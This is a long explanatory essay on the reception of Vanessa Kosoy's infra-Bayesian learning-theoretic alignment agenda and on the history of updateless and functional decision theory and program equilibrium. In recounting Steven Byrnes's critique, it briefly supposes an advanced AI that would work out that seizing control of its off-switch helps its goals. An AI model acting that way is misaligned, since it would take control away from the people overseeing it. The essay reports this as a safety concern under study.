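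Two older problems keep the bandit theorems from providing any such guarantee. One is traps, which are actions that nobody can undo. If an agent gets a single choice between two doors, one leading to permanent reward and the other to permanent loss, no learning method can guarantee low regret. Matolcsi notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what to do then. The other is the password problem. A password of 20 binary digits contains very little information but takes about half a million guesses on average to find, so no bound on regret can depend only on how much there is to learn. The published theorems avoid traps because every round of a bandit, and every episode in Appel and Kosoy's version of reinforcement learning, gives the learner the same choices again.

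## Who took up the learning-theoretic agenda, and when?

Kosoy wrote or co-wrote all four sets of theorems, so none of them counts as uptake. Other people cited the 2020 posts on infra-Bayesianism within months, began extending the theory about two years later, and first implemented part of it in May 2026. No AI company has publicly reported using it to train a model.

### A theory on a blog, 2018 to 2021

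Kosoy earned a bachelor's degree in mathematics and then worked in the software industry, mostly on computer vision. She told the interviewer Will Petillo that she came across work on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter more or less at random, found the blog LessWrong, and started posting her own ideas there. She was then invited to workshops, and eventually the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley began paying her. A later grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let her work full-time.

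The posts that introduced infra-Bayesianism appeared in August 2020. Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, had planned a short summary of Kosoy's scattered earlier posts, but the mathematics didn't work, and five months later the two had a new theory. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel credits Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and warns that nobody could read the sequence in one sitting. Readers could join a group reading on a chat server. MIRI linked to the introduction in its review of the year that December. A link is the weakest form of uptake, but this one came from Berkeley and took only four months.

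Few readers seem to have gone much further than the introduction. On LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* page, the introduction has 111 points from readers' votes and 62 comments. The two technical posts that came out with it have 41 and 22 points, and the five proof sections have 8 each. A video series for beginners, posted in 2022, has 140 points.

### Byrnes's doubts

In September 2021, Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies brain-like algorithms, published *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, a long assessment with Kosoy's replies alongside. Byrnes rated his confidence as low.

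He tests the agenda on a proposal Kosoy made that March. It requires that an AI not make things worse, judged by the user's beliefs, than the user would alone. The AI and the user share a keyboard, and the AI watches the user to learn what they tend to do and how they later rate the results. It might then draw five samples of what the user could do in the next hour and carry out the most promising one. If the user had at most a 1% chance of causing a disaster in that hour, the AI has at most a 5% chance. The AI takes over only when the likely gain outweighs the extra risk.

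Byrnes accepts that this would be safe if the AI's predictions were accurate, but doubts that a harmless system could predict that well. If the user is about to type a new idea about alignment, the AI must already have had the same idea and worked through its consequences to predict how it will turn out. Byrnes thinks this takes an AI that tries out thoughts and learns which ones are useful, much as a player learns a video game. Such an AI would set itself subgoals and make plans, and it might work out that seizing control of its off-switch would help it understand the subject. The danger would then arise while the AI was still forming its beliefs. Byrnes expects that nobody could prove a regret bound for such a system without explicitly dealing with these failures.

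Kosoy answered with her comparison to cryptography, where one can prove a protocol secure without listing the possible attacks. She agreed that an advanced AI would have to learn from its own thoughts, and said she was trying to formalise that. She also said she had no particular class of algorithms in mind, because a regret bound is a standard that any good learning algorithm should meet.

She is right that a proven bound would rule out any failure that lowers the AI's score enough, whether or not the proof mentions that failure. But this doesn't make the bound easier to prove, and none of the four later papers deals with a learner that reasons about its own thinking. Byrnes nonetheless called the work great and urged Kosoy to continue.

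### Hiring and money, 2022 to 2026

David Manheim directs the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli charity, and Kosoy sits on its board. In April 2022, with a grant from the FTX Future Fund, Kosoy advertised through ALTER for a mathematician to join her. The researcher could work from almost anywhere, for $60,000 to $180,000 a year, but would need to produce results with little or no guidance. Knowledge of alignment was useful but not essential. When a reader suggested advertising on a job site for academic mathematicians, Kosoy replied that she didn't understand the academic job market and had planned to advertise more widely later.

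That September ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution to the agenda, with a year to enter and a possible job for the winner. It received one entry, which it judged insufficient. FTX went bankrupt in the meantime, and ALTER returned the roughly two-thirds of its grant that it had not yet spent or committed. But when ALTER asked around in 2023 for people interested in mathematical alignment, well over 100 responded. Plenty of people knew about this kind of work and liked the idea, but hardly any could or would do it unaided.

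By the end of 2023, an affiliated project in the United States had hired one researcher, Gergely Szucs, and ALTER had won $339,900 in new grants, including $316,900 from Lightspeed Grants for learning theory and mathematical alignment. The research later moved to CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. CORAL's team was Kosoy and Appel when it sought money on the crowdfunding site Manifund to hire a third researcher. The appeal is undated, but it had closed by March 2026 without raising any money or receiving any comments.

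That failure looks worse than it was. In the appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy reports spending about $400,000 over the previous year. The money came from MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a donor lottery, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme now lists its learning-theory project with Kosoy as closed. But according to ALTER, by mid-2026 Kosoy and her team had funding until about the end of 2027 from ARIA, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and Coefficient Giving. ALTER now works mainly on AI policy and standards, and gives CORAL only some administrative help.

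Kosoy also has colleagues nearby who can check a regret bound, though she may be far from other alignment researchers. She is a doctoral student in the learning theorist Shay Moran's group at the Technion, and she describes her doctoral research and her work for CORAL as "one and the same".

### Making the theory readable

Adam Shimi published the first outside explanation of infra-Bayesianism in January 2021. In March the podcast AXRP (2021) devoted an episode to the theory. A year later Kosoy advertised a job for someone to help communicate it, and the advertisement has more points on LessWrong than the original introduction. By the summer of 2025 at least seven people other than the inventors had written their own introductions.

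The theory they were explaining kept changing. In a later review of the 2020 introduction, one of the inventors wrote that new connections kept turning up, that many of the posts could now be explained better from scratch, and that a "living textbook" was under way. The introduction now carries a note that its notation is obsolete, with a recommendation to read a newer series by Brittany Gelb instead.

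John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, complained more bluntly that the existing posts on infra-Bayesianism rederived a good deal of game theory in needlessly abstract language without mentioning it. In March 2023, in a post titled *$500 Bounty/Contest*, he offered money for an explanation in the language of game theory. As Wentworth understood it, an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that imagines itself in a two-player game, in which an adversary sets everything the agent is unsure of and one side's gain is the other's loss. In these terms, credal sets must be convex because an adversary that can choose either of two environments can also toss a coin between them.

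Other readers added $980 to the prize. One contributor then heard from someone who had studied the theory closely that it might not be very insightful, and began to expect disappointment. No entry did quite what Wentworth had asked, but he paid David Matolcsi 75% of the pot, or $1,110, for an explanation without mathematics. A commenter recalled Kosoy saying in person that the game-theoretic reading basically works, and that she had a result somewhere about the equivalence. If so, a translation that would have helped many readers existed in some form, but they learned of it secondhand.

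### Extensions and the first implementation

By then other people had started to add results. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024) argues that when two infra-Bayesian agents play the same game repeatedly, they usually reach an outcome that neither could improve on without making the other worse off. In April 2025 Marcus Ogren posted a version of physicalism without the monotonicity principle. In *Theoretical research of inductive reasoning building on LTA*, a proposal on Manifund, another researcher asks for money to look for a better measure of simplicity than AIXI's. Szucs also worked on physicalism, but the project paid him, so his work is partly the project's own progress and partly uptake by others.

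David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, was the best-placed person to take an interest. He launched ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme and is now its technical advisor. In July 2026 he posted an introduction to imprecise beliefs in which a belief scores every probability distribution by how badly it clashes with what the believer thinks. Credal sets are a special case, and so are the more general objects that Kosoy and Appel devised. Dalrymple also stated a theorem that one type of these objects corresponds exactly to the beliefs in a decision theory by the academic computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Samantha Leung. The extension is modest, but it connects the agenda to a literature that its early readers seldom heard about.

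The implementation appeared in May 2026, almost six years after the first posts, in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026). The agent stores its beliefs as a finite list of items, each combining a probability distribution, a weight, and the offset that the infra-Bayesian update needs. A credal set usually contains infinitely many distributions, but only its corners can determine the worst case, so the program discards the rest. Updating never creates a new corner. Each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a fixed list, follows the one with the highest, and updates on what it observes.

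Aryal and colleagues first confirmed on four two-armed bandits that an agent with no worst-case uncertainty behaves exactly like a Bayesian. They then tried a bandit whose first arm wins with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and whose second wins with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, with new values each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always plays the second arm, which guarantees an average of 0.4 points. At worst it falls 0.3 points a round behind the better arm, whereas an agent that always plays the first arm can fall 0.5 behind. The Bayesian agents that did worse were each certain of one extreme case from the start, and the team acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have picked the second arm.

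For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability *α*, taking only the closed box earns 10*α* dollars on average and taking both earns 11 − 10*α*, so taking one box is better when *α* is above 0.55. In simulations of 1,000 episodes, the agent made the better choice on either side of that threshold. But its programmers had given it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn, and an evidential decision theorist would have earned the same amount.

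In the most informative experiment, the agent chooses between two arms, one of which may be a trap. One arm wins 70% of the time and the other 30%, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, that is all it has to learn. In a risky world, the arm that wins more often also occasionally loses the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while the Bayesian agents start with a fixed estimate.

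| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, estimate 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian that is badly wrong about the danger, and no better than one that is right. When the world is probably safe, its caution loses it many points. Each pull of the poorer arm in a safe world loses 0.4 points, so a regret of 39.6 means that it chose that arm 99 times. The comparison also favors the infra-Bayesian agent more than it appears to. The regrets in the table imply that the trap goes off on about 1% of pulls, for an average loss of 10 points a pull. The better arm's advantage is only 0.4 points, so a Bayesian that knew which arm was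 which would avoid the trap as long as it gave the risky world more than a 4% chance. The Bayesian in the experiment did so badly because it put that chance at 1%.

Aryal and colleagues call the program a proof of concept. It handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only problems in which one choice doesn't affect the next. Its regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds. They did not test it against existing robust reinforcement learning methods, which also plan for the worst case. The program therefore counts as the third grade of uptake, implementation, but it implements a very small part of the agenda.

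The fifteen authors did the work in SPAR, a remote research programme, under Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. Their affiliations are in six countries, including Argentina and Switzerland. Only one author is at a Bay Area university, and the group does not include Kosoy or Appel.

### Difficulty, relevance or distance?

The record most directly supports the explanation that the agenda was difficult. Over 100 people expressed interest in mathematical alignment, but only one entered the prize contest. Readers kept asking for explanations, and paid for one. Aryal and colleagues cite two of Gelb's introductory posts, the first published only a year before their paper. This fits the idea that people had been waiting for clearer writing, but one implementation is thin evidence, and students in a research programme often build what their mentor proposes.

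Some people understood the theory and still had doubts, which its difficulty can't explain. Byrnes followed the argument but doubted that it would apply to the kind of AI he expects. Matolcsi, who Wentworth thought had explained the theory better than anyone else, also wrote the main criticism of its guarantees. Kosoy told Petillo that her programme doesn't focus on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, because nobody yet understands it mathematically. She hopes to bring it in once somebody does, and one of the main areas of work listed in CORAL's appeal is a theory that might explain why deep learning generalises. Until the programme covers deep learning, an engineer at an AI company has little to apply. MIRI turned to policy because it thought powerful AI would arrive before the theory was ready.

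Distance is the weakest of the three explanations, at least in its simple form. The ideas were online from the first day, people in Berkeley and London noticed and funded them, and the group that finally wrote the code was itself scattered. Distance may have mattered more for training. Matolcsi wrote his review as a MATS fellow, and Kosoy planned to mentor fellows in that programme herself. A newcomer who could ask her questions every week might have got through material that people reading alone could not. The remote job was for someone who needed almost no guidance, so it didn't provide that kind of help.

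Some of these explanations could be tested. If distance from Kosoy matters, people who have worked alongside her should extend the theory more often than equally able people who have only read it, and a count of her fellows' later work would show whether they do. Relevance would be the better explanation if uptake stayed low after the writing improved, then rose once somebody proved a useful theorem about neural networks or beat existing robust methods on a practical task. The recent bandit papers offer a third test, since they use the standard language of learning theory and readers don't need to care about alignment to follow them. If learning theorists with no interest in AI risk start building on them while alignment researchers still don't, neither the mathematics nor the distance to Haifa can be the main obstacle.

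## How did a decision theory for AI develop among scattered researchers?

Kosoy's agenda grew from one person's ideas. Nine years before she described it, several people on the same forum, LessWrong, began asking how a program should choose when others can predict its choices. They worked mostly online, through posts and a mailing list, and met only occasionally.

Wei Dai proposed what became updateless decision theory in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai had sent a precursor to a mailing list ten years earlier, according to the *Timeline of decision theory*, a wiki page that Issa Rice started. The 2009 post combined Dai's ideas with others from the forum, because the forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, seemed unlikely to publish his own "timeless" theory soon. One commenter asked how anyone was supposed to follow a discussion that kept referring to unpublished work.

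Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, *S*. It has its own source code and an input *X*, which contains everything it remembers and observes, and it must return an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S*. If a predictor in that world runs a copy of *S*, or any program that always gives the same answers, the choice of *Y* also determines what the predictor's program returns. *S* computes how the world would run for each possible *Y* and returns the *Y* with the highest expected utility.

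### Paying after the coin has landed

Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle that Vladimir Nesov had posted that March. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. On tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent starts with $100. With a perfect predictor, it ends up with these amounts:

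| Policy | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

If the coin lands heads, an agent that updates on this concludes that it can't get the $10,000 and that paying would only lose it $100, so it refuses. The LessWrong wiki's page on *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential decision theory both lead to this refusal, although an agent following either would have agreed to pay if asked before the toss. An updateless agent still gives both sides of the coin their original weight, so it compares $5,050 with $100 and pays.

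The predictor only has to be right more than 50.5% of the time for paying to be the better policy. If it is right with probability *p*, paying averages 50 + 5,000*p* dollars and refusing averages 100 + 5,000(1 − *p*).

The wiki page's argument for handing over $100 for nothing, which looks perverse to anyone who has already seen heads, is about AI design. An AI that expects to regret its later choices has a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, which is risky. It avoids this problem if it already follows the best policy, because it then has no reason to rewrite itself.

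An agent following Dai's theory can still use evidence to make predictions. In another of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white. The algorithm never updates a probability, yet the policy with the best average score gives red a 4/9 chance after one red ball is drawn, just as a Bayesian would. The two approaches give different answers about the coin because what the agent gets on tails depends on what it would do on heads.

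The first version had a bug, which Dai fixed in February 2010. It chose an output for one input at a time. Imagine two copies of a program, one of which receives the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each must say A or B, and they win only if their letters differ. The best letter for the first copy depends on what the second will say, and the second has the same difficulty. The revised algorithm chooses its answers to all possible inputs together, so it can settle on "A for 1, B for 2" and win. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the quantity to maximise as

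EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*),

where *f* is a complete table of inputs and outputs, *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its utility, *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements *f*, and the sum runs over all histories. The calculation uses no observations, so the algorithm needs to do it only once.

Most of the difficulty lies in *M*. Working out what the world would do if *S* returned something else means answering a mathematical question, and no real program can answer all such questions. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" subroutine that supplied the probabilities, and called the problem open. A second open problem was how to translate human preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

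Parts of the idea already existed in philosophy. According to the timeline's notes, David Gauthier argued in 1994 for choosing whole policies, and Christopher Meacham published a similar decision procedure in 2010, a year after Dai's post.

### How two programs can prove their way to cooperation

The same circle took up the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players separately choose whether to cooperate or defect. Caspar Oesterheld, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, described a simple version in episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). A player who defects takes $1, and a player who cooperates gives the other player $3. If both cooperate, each gets $3, and if both defect, each gets $1. But a player always earns $1 more by defecting, whatever the other does.

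The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's code. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one. Economists and computer scientists had studied this setting since the 1980s, and by Oesterheld's rough count had reinvented it three times. Their usual solution was a program that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. A player facing it gets $3 by submitting the same program and at most $1 by submitting anything else. But as Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), adding a comment to one copy makes both copies defect. Running the other program to see what it does also fails, because two programs that do this run each other forever.

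Vladimir Slepnev, posting as Cousin it in *AI cooperation in practice*, suggested searching for proofs instead. The simplest program of this type, later named FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent, but a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that they cooperate.

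A formal system such as ordinary arithmetic cannot show, in general, that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem says that if the system can show this for one particular statement, in the form "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true", then it can also prove *P* itself. Let *A* mean "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* mean "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument then runs as follows:

1. From the code, if *A* has a proof then *B* is true, and if *B* has a proof then *A* is true.
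2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, both are true.
3. Anyone with a proof of "*A* and *B*" also has a proof of each.
4. So if "*A* and *B*" has a proof, then "*A* and *B*" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, "*A* and *B*" has a proof.
6. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

Slepnev's version shows where the proof comes from in the fifth step, which can seem like a trick. Let *P* be "both programs cooperate". Logicians know how to write a sentence *L* that means "if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true". Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that *L* has one. Together the two proofs give a proof of *P*, and by the fourth step *P* is true. So if *L* has a proof, then *P* is true, which is what *L* means. This reasoning is therefore a proof of *L*, and *P* follows.

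Slepnev also tracked the length of each proof, since a real program has to stop searching at some point. The argument works if the limit on proof length is high enough, and the two programs can have different limits and even different proof systems. (Slepnev's own programs looked for a slightly different proof, that both would give the same output.) Critch later proved a general version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

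This argument doesn't depend on cooperation being good. Two programs that defect when they can prove the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect for the same reason, so the programmer has to choose which proof the programs look for.

The best-known paper on the subject is *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014). They credit Slepnev with the theorem about FairBot and reproduce the proof with permission. They also try to fix what they see as FairBot's main fault, which is that it cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, and so gives up the extra dollar it would get by defecting. Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that the other program will cooperate with it and that the other program would defect against a program that always defects.

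| Program | Against one that always cooperates | Against one that always defects | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates only with identical code | Defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | Defects | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |

PrudentBot needs a stronger proof system for its second test. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it must prove that the copy would defect against the program that always defects. The copy would defect unless arithmetic could prove the false statement that this program cooperates. An inconsistent arithmetic could prove anything, including this, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. So the stronger system adds the consistency of arithmetic as an axiom.

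Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting the trusting program by comparing it to a cold virus. Nobody thinks a person with a cold should go out and infect friends to repay the virus, even though it could be treated as a player that cooperated by not mutating into something worse. Oesterheld is less sure that the exploitation is safe when a strategic opponent wrote the program. The opponent might sometimes submit a program that always cooperates, and sometimes one that cooperates only with programs that would not exploit the first. PrudentBot would gain $1 by exploiting the first program but lose $2 against the second, because it and the second program would both defect and get $1 each instead of $3.

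The paper also shows that no program can be best against every opponent, because for any program, another could exist that cooperates with every program except that one. The paper's answer to whether intelligent agents will cooperate in real one-shot dilemmas is "no, not yet", since its proofs assume a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and possibly an enormous amount of computation.

### Three weeks in Berkeley

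The 2014 paper came out of a workshop that MIRI held in Berkeley in April 2013. MIRI's *Research Workshops* lists where the paper's six authors worked at the time. Paul Christiano, at the University of California, Berkeley, and Yudkowsky, at MIRI, were based in the Bay Area. Benya Fallenstein travelled from the University of Bristol and Patrick LaVictoire from the University of Wisconsin. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff worked for Google, but the list doesn't give their cities.

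The workshop lasted three weeks and had twelve participants, five of whom stayed throughout, according to MIRI's *2013 in Review*. MIRI wanted to try as many open problems as possible with as many people as possible, to learn which problems were tractable. Cooperation between programs was one of the three that showed the most progress. In *Greetings from The Executive Director*, Muehlhauser describes the group as Yudkowsky and eleven visitors from North America and Europe.

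The others improved work that LaVictoire had already done on the problem, and the central theorem was Slepnev's. Slepnev is not on the April list but attended a decision theory workshop in Berkeley that September, as did Dai, whose affiliation MIRI gives as "independent".

An earlier meeting, a decision theory workshop that MIRI held in March 2010, may have mattered just as much. Its participants included Dai, Yudkowsky, Stuart Armstrong and Gary Drescher. Afterwards they set up a mailing list, which MIRI credits with much of the progress on these theories over the next few years, mostly by people outside the institute, such as Dai, Slepnev, Armstrong and Nesov. MIRI classes most work on updateless decision theory as something it "enabled" but did not really produce. A few meetings, a forum and a mailing list seem to have been enough for this group to find ideas, though writing a joint paper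 took three weeks in one place.

Researchers who were not on the private list, even those in Berkeley, learned of some ideas later than subscribers on other continents. Drescher proposed a difficult test case on the list in April 2010, in which an agent can simulate the predictor that is trying to predict it, and Slepnev published it only in May 2011. Dai proposed a further version of the theory on the list in 2011, and the first public description in the timeline is from September 2013.

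Filan, who lived in Berkeley at the time, remembers a few years when somebody would explain Löb's theorem every couple of weeks. He suspects that the authors thought of it because they were already stuck on the "Löbian obstacle", the difficulty of getting a program to trust a successor that uses the same proof system. That could explain why the idea spread so easily in Berkeley, but it explains less well where the idea came from, since the paper credits the proof to Slepnev.

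Few senior academics came to the workshops. The 35 participants in 2013 were mostly graduate students, postdocs and independent researchers. Almost all were under 30, and only three held a university post at assistant professor level or above. Leading researchers told MIRI that its work was not formal enough, or took too much effort to understand. MIRI also found earlier related work in the academic literature for every open problem Yudkowsky had described.

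### Cooperation without proofs

Oesterheld took up these questions at the Foundational Research Institute in Germany, before moving to Duke University and then Carnegie Mellon. The institute has since moved to London and become the Center on Long-Term Risk. His long 2017 paper is about correlated decisions. If two agents reason alike, one's choice is evidence about the other's, even if they can never communicate. Oesterheld argued that in a large enough universe many distant agents would reason alike, and that each would then have a reason to promote a compromise between all their values.

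It is hard to tell how closely another person's reasoning matches your own, but identical copies of software are common. Oesterheld told AXRP in 2023 that he considers the most central problem of cooperative AI to be the one that arises when two companies or governments each build an AI system and the systems then interact, with something to gain from cooperation and some potential for conflict.

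His paper on robust program equilibrium gives such systems a way to cooperate without searching for proofs. The program for the prisoner's dilemma has two steps:

1. With a small probability *ε*, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, simulate the other program playing against this one, and copy what it does.

When two of these programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. But at every level there is a chance *ε* that the simulation stops with "cooperate", and each level above then copies that answer. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and if *ε* is 1%, the process takes 99 simulations on average.

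It also pays to cooperate with this program. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability *q* each time it runs. Oesterheld's program then cooperates with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*, and the opponent's average payoff in dollars is

(1 − *q*) + 3[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*q*] = 1 + 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*q*.

This rises with *q* as long as *ε* is below two-thirds. With *ε* at 1%, always defecting earns $1.03 and always cooperating earns $3.

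Filan thought the simulation was wasteful, since the number of rounds grows as *ε* shrinks, while a proof takes the same effort however small *ε* is. Oesterheld replied that a clever compiler could recognise the pattern and skip to the answer. He also showed in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the two approaches work together. A program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, the other will too" can easily prove this about Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates anyway or copies its opponent. Both programs therefore cooperate.

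Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer found that, with three players, private randomness limits which outcomes the programs can sustain. Suppose Alice's program defects at random a small fraction of the time, and the other two can punish her only by acting together. Each simulates Alice's program with its own random numbers, so one simulation may show her defecting while the other shows her cooperating. If all the programs share one public sequence of random numbers, the simulations match and the limit disappears.

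Game theorists usually welcome results showing that many outcomes are stable, but Oesterheld has mixed feelings about them because many of those outcomes are bad for somebody. Programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily on fair terms. One program could always cooperate while the other cooperates only 60% of the time and threatens to defect permanently if the first ever defects. The first would average $1.80 and the second $3.40, and the first would keep cooperating because mutual defection pays only $1.

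When Oesterheld and his co-authors presented this work at AAAI, a large academic AI conference, a game theorist was puzzled that they had no formal definition of "robust". Oesterheld agrees that robustness remains an intuitive notion. A LessWrong reader might have raised this too, but a conference is a more reliable place to meet someone who knows the standard definitions and expects one.

Oesterheld has also worked on the gap that Dai filled with "mathematical intuition". Ordinary theories of rational choice assume that an agent knows every mathematical truth, so they don't help with a bet about a remote digit of π. In his theory of bounded inductive rationality, an agent faces a series of decisions. It must keep testing every efficiently computable hypothesis about which choices bring high rewards, and rely on those whose predictions hold up. Such agents learn to treat digits they can't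 compute as if they were random.

### Learners that a predictor can read

All the programs so far follow rules that a person wrote, whereas most modern AI systems learn what to do from rewards. In 2021, Bell, Linsefors, Oesterheld and Skalse studied how reinforcement learners behave when rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. They considered learners that estimate the value of each action and favour the one with the highest estimate. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, such learners can settle only on a "ratifiable" policy and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if no other choice looks better once the environment has adjusted to it.

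In Newcomb's problem, an open box holds $1,000 and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Suppose a learner takes only the closed box with probability *p*, and a predictor knows *p* but not what the learner will do in a given round, so it fills the closed box with probability *p*. Taking only the closed box then earns *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both earns $1,000 more, so the learner starts taking both more often. As *p* falls, both choices earn less, but taking both still earns $1,000 more than taking one. The learner ends up with $1,000 a round, though it could have earned $1,000,000 a round by always taking only the closed box.

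This is the closest the work comes to current training methods, but the theorem doesn't automatically apply to language models. Developers mostly train them by adjusting the policy directly, without estimating a value for each action.

Language models also learn about decision theory from human writing. In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors released a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions have agreed answers and test whether a model understands the theories. Others ask for a choice in cases where theorists disagree. Models differed widely in their choices, and those that understood the theories better tended to favour evidential decision theory, which recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem. These results are better evidence of how models answer written puzzles than of what an AI agent would do if it met a copy of itself during a job, and models have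 changed a great deal since then.

### Schwarz and functional decision theory

In October 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, posted a paper on functional decision theory, which is closely related to Dai's theory. An agent's decision procedure is a mathematical function, and a copy or a good predictor of the agent evaluates the same function. The agent should therefore consider what would happen if that function gave each possible answer, and choose the answer with the best results.

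The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it. Schwarz then published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*, partly to explain why the theory had trouble gaining acceptance among philosophers.

In one example, a blackmail victim can avoid ruin by paying $1, with no chance of a repeat. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because blackmailers seldom target people who would refuse. Schwarz calls this insane, because the blackmail has already happened and nothing the victim does now can undo it.

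When the demand is only $1, the theory's recommendation depends on how accurately the blackmailer predicts who would pay. Suppose exposure costs $100,000 and the blackmailer misjudges 1% of people. Those who would pay lose 99 cents on average, and those who would refuse lose $1,000, so even an agent that chooses between whole policies should pay. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. The disagreement is clearer if the demand is $10,000. People who would pay then lose $9,900 on average, against $1,000 for those who would refuse, yet anyone who has already received the demand saves $90,000 by paying.

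One commenter replied that the case is contradictory if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, since a person who would refuse never receives the demand. Schwarz answered that the examples assume very reliable predictors, not perfect ones. Another defender, writing on LessWrong as dxu, argued that the victim can't assume the situation is real, because it might be the one the blackmailer imagines when deciding whether to send the demand. In that case, refusing prevents the real demand. Schwarz was sure of being real, and found no argument in the reply that this reasoning should matter to a rational choice.

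The two sides measure success differently, so neither can settle the dispute by pointing to which agent ends up richer. Schwarz compares what two agents get from the same situation, whatever led to it. Yudkowsky and Soares also count the situations an agent avoids because of the kind of agent it is. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wants to build a successful agent would count those too, and anyone designing an AI is in that engineer's position.

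But Schwarz thinks the engineer could more simply keep causal decision theory and change what the agent wants. An agent proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to giving in would refuse blackmail, and one that cared about its twin would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, though Schwarz says the problem almost never arises in worlds like ours. That is a fair point about people, but it is weaker for software because software's choices are much easier to predict.

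Schwarz's technical complaint is harder to answer. If a function returns *A*, then "the function returns *B*" is mathematically false, like "there is a largest prime". Mathematicians reason from such suppositions only to reach a contradiction, and anything follows from a contradiction, including that the closed box is full and that it is empty. Functional decision theory needs some other way to reason from a mathematical falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares identified this as their main open question, which Dai had left to mathematical intuition eight years earlier. The problem doesn't arise for FairBot, because it acts only on what it can prove and never has to suppose anything false.

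Schwarz also complained that the paper didn't mention similar proposals by Gauthier and Justin Fisher. He wrote that it failed mainly because it wasn't clear or accurate enough, not because its authors were outsiders. They worked in Berkeley, at the centre of alignment research, but had no colleague who knew the philosophical literature and could have caught these problems before a referee did.

### What reached the companies

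There is no public record of an AI company training its deployed models on any of these theories, but some of the people who worked on them joined AI companies. Christiano was at OpenAI by November 2017, according to MIRI's workshop list. Arb Research lists Ben Levinstein and Johannes Treutlein among the safety researchers at Anthropic. Levinstein attended a MIRI decision theory workshop in 2015, while at Oxford, and wrote a paper on functional decision theory with Soares. Treutlein compiled a list of decision theories with Oesterheld. Their jobs at Anthropic don't show that the company uses these theories, since both might have been hired for different work.

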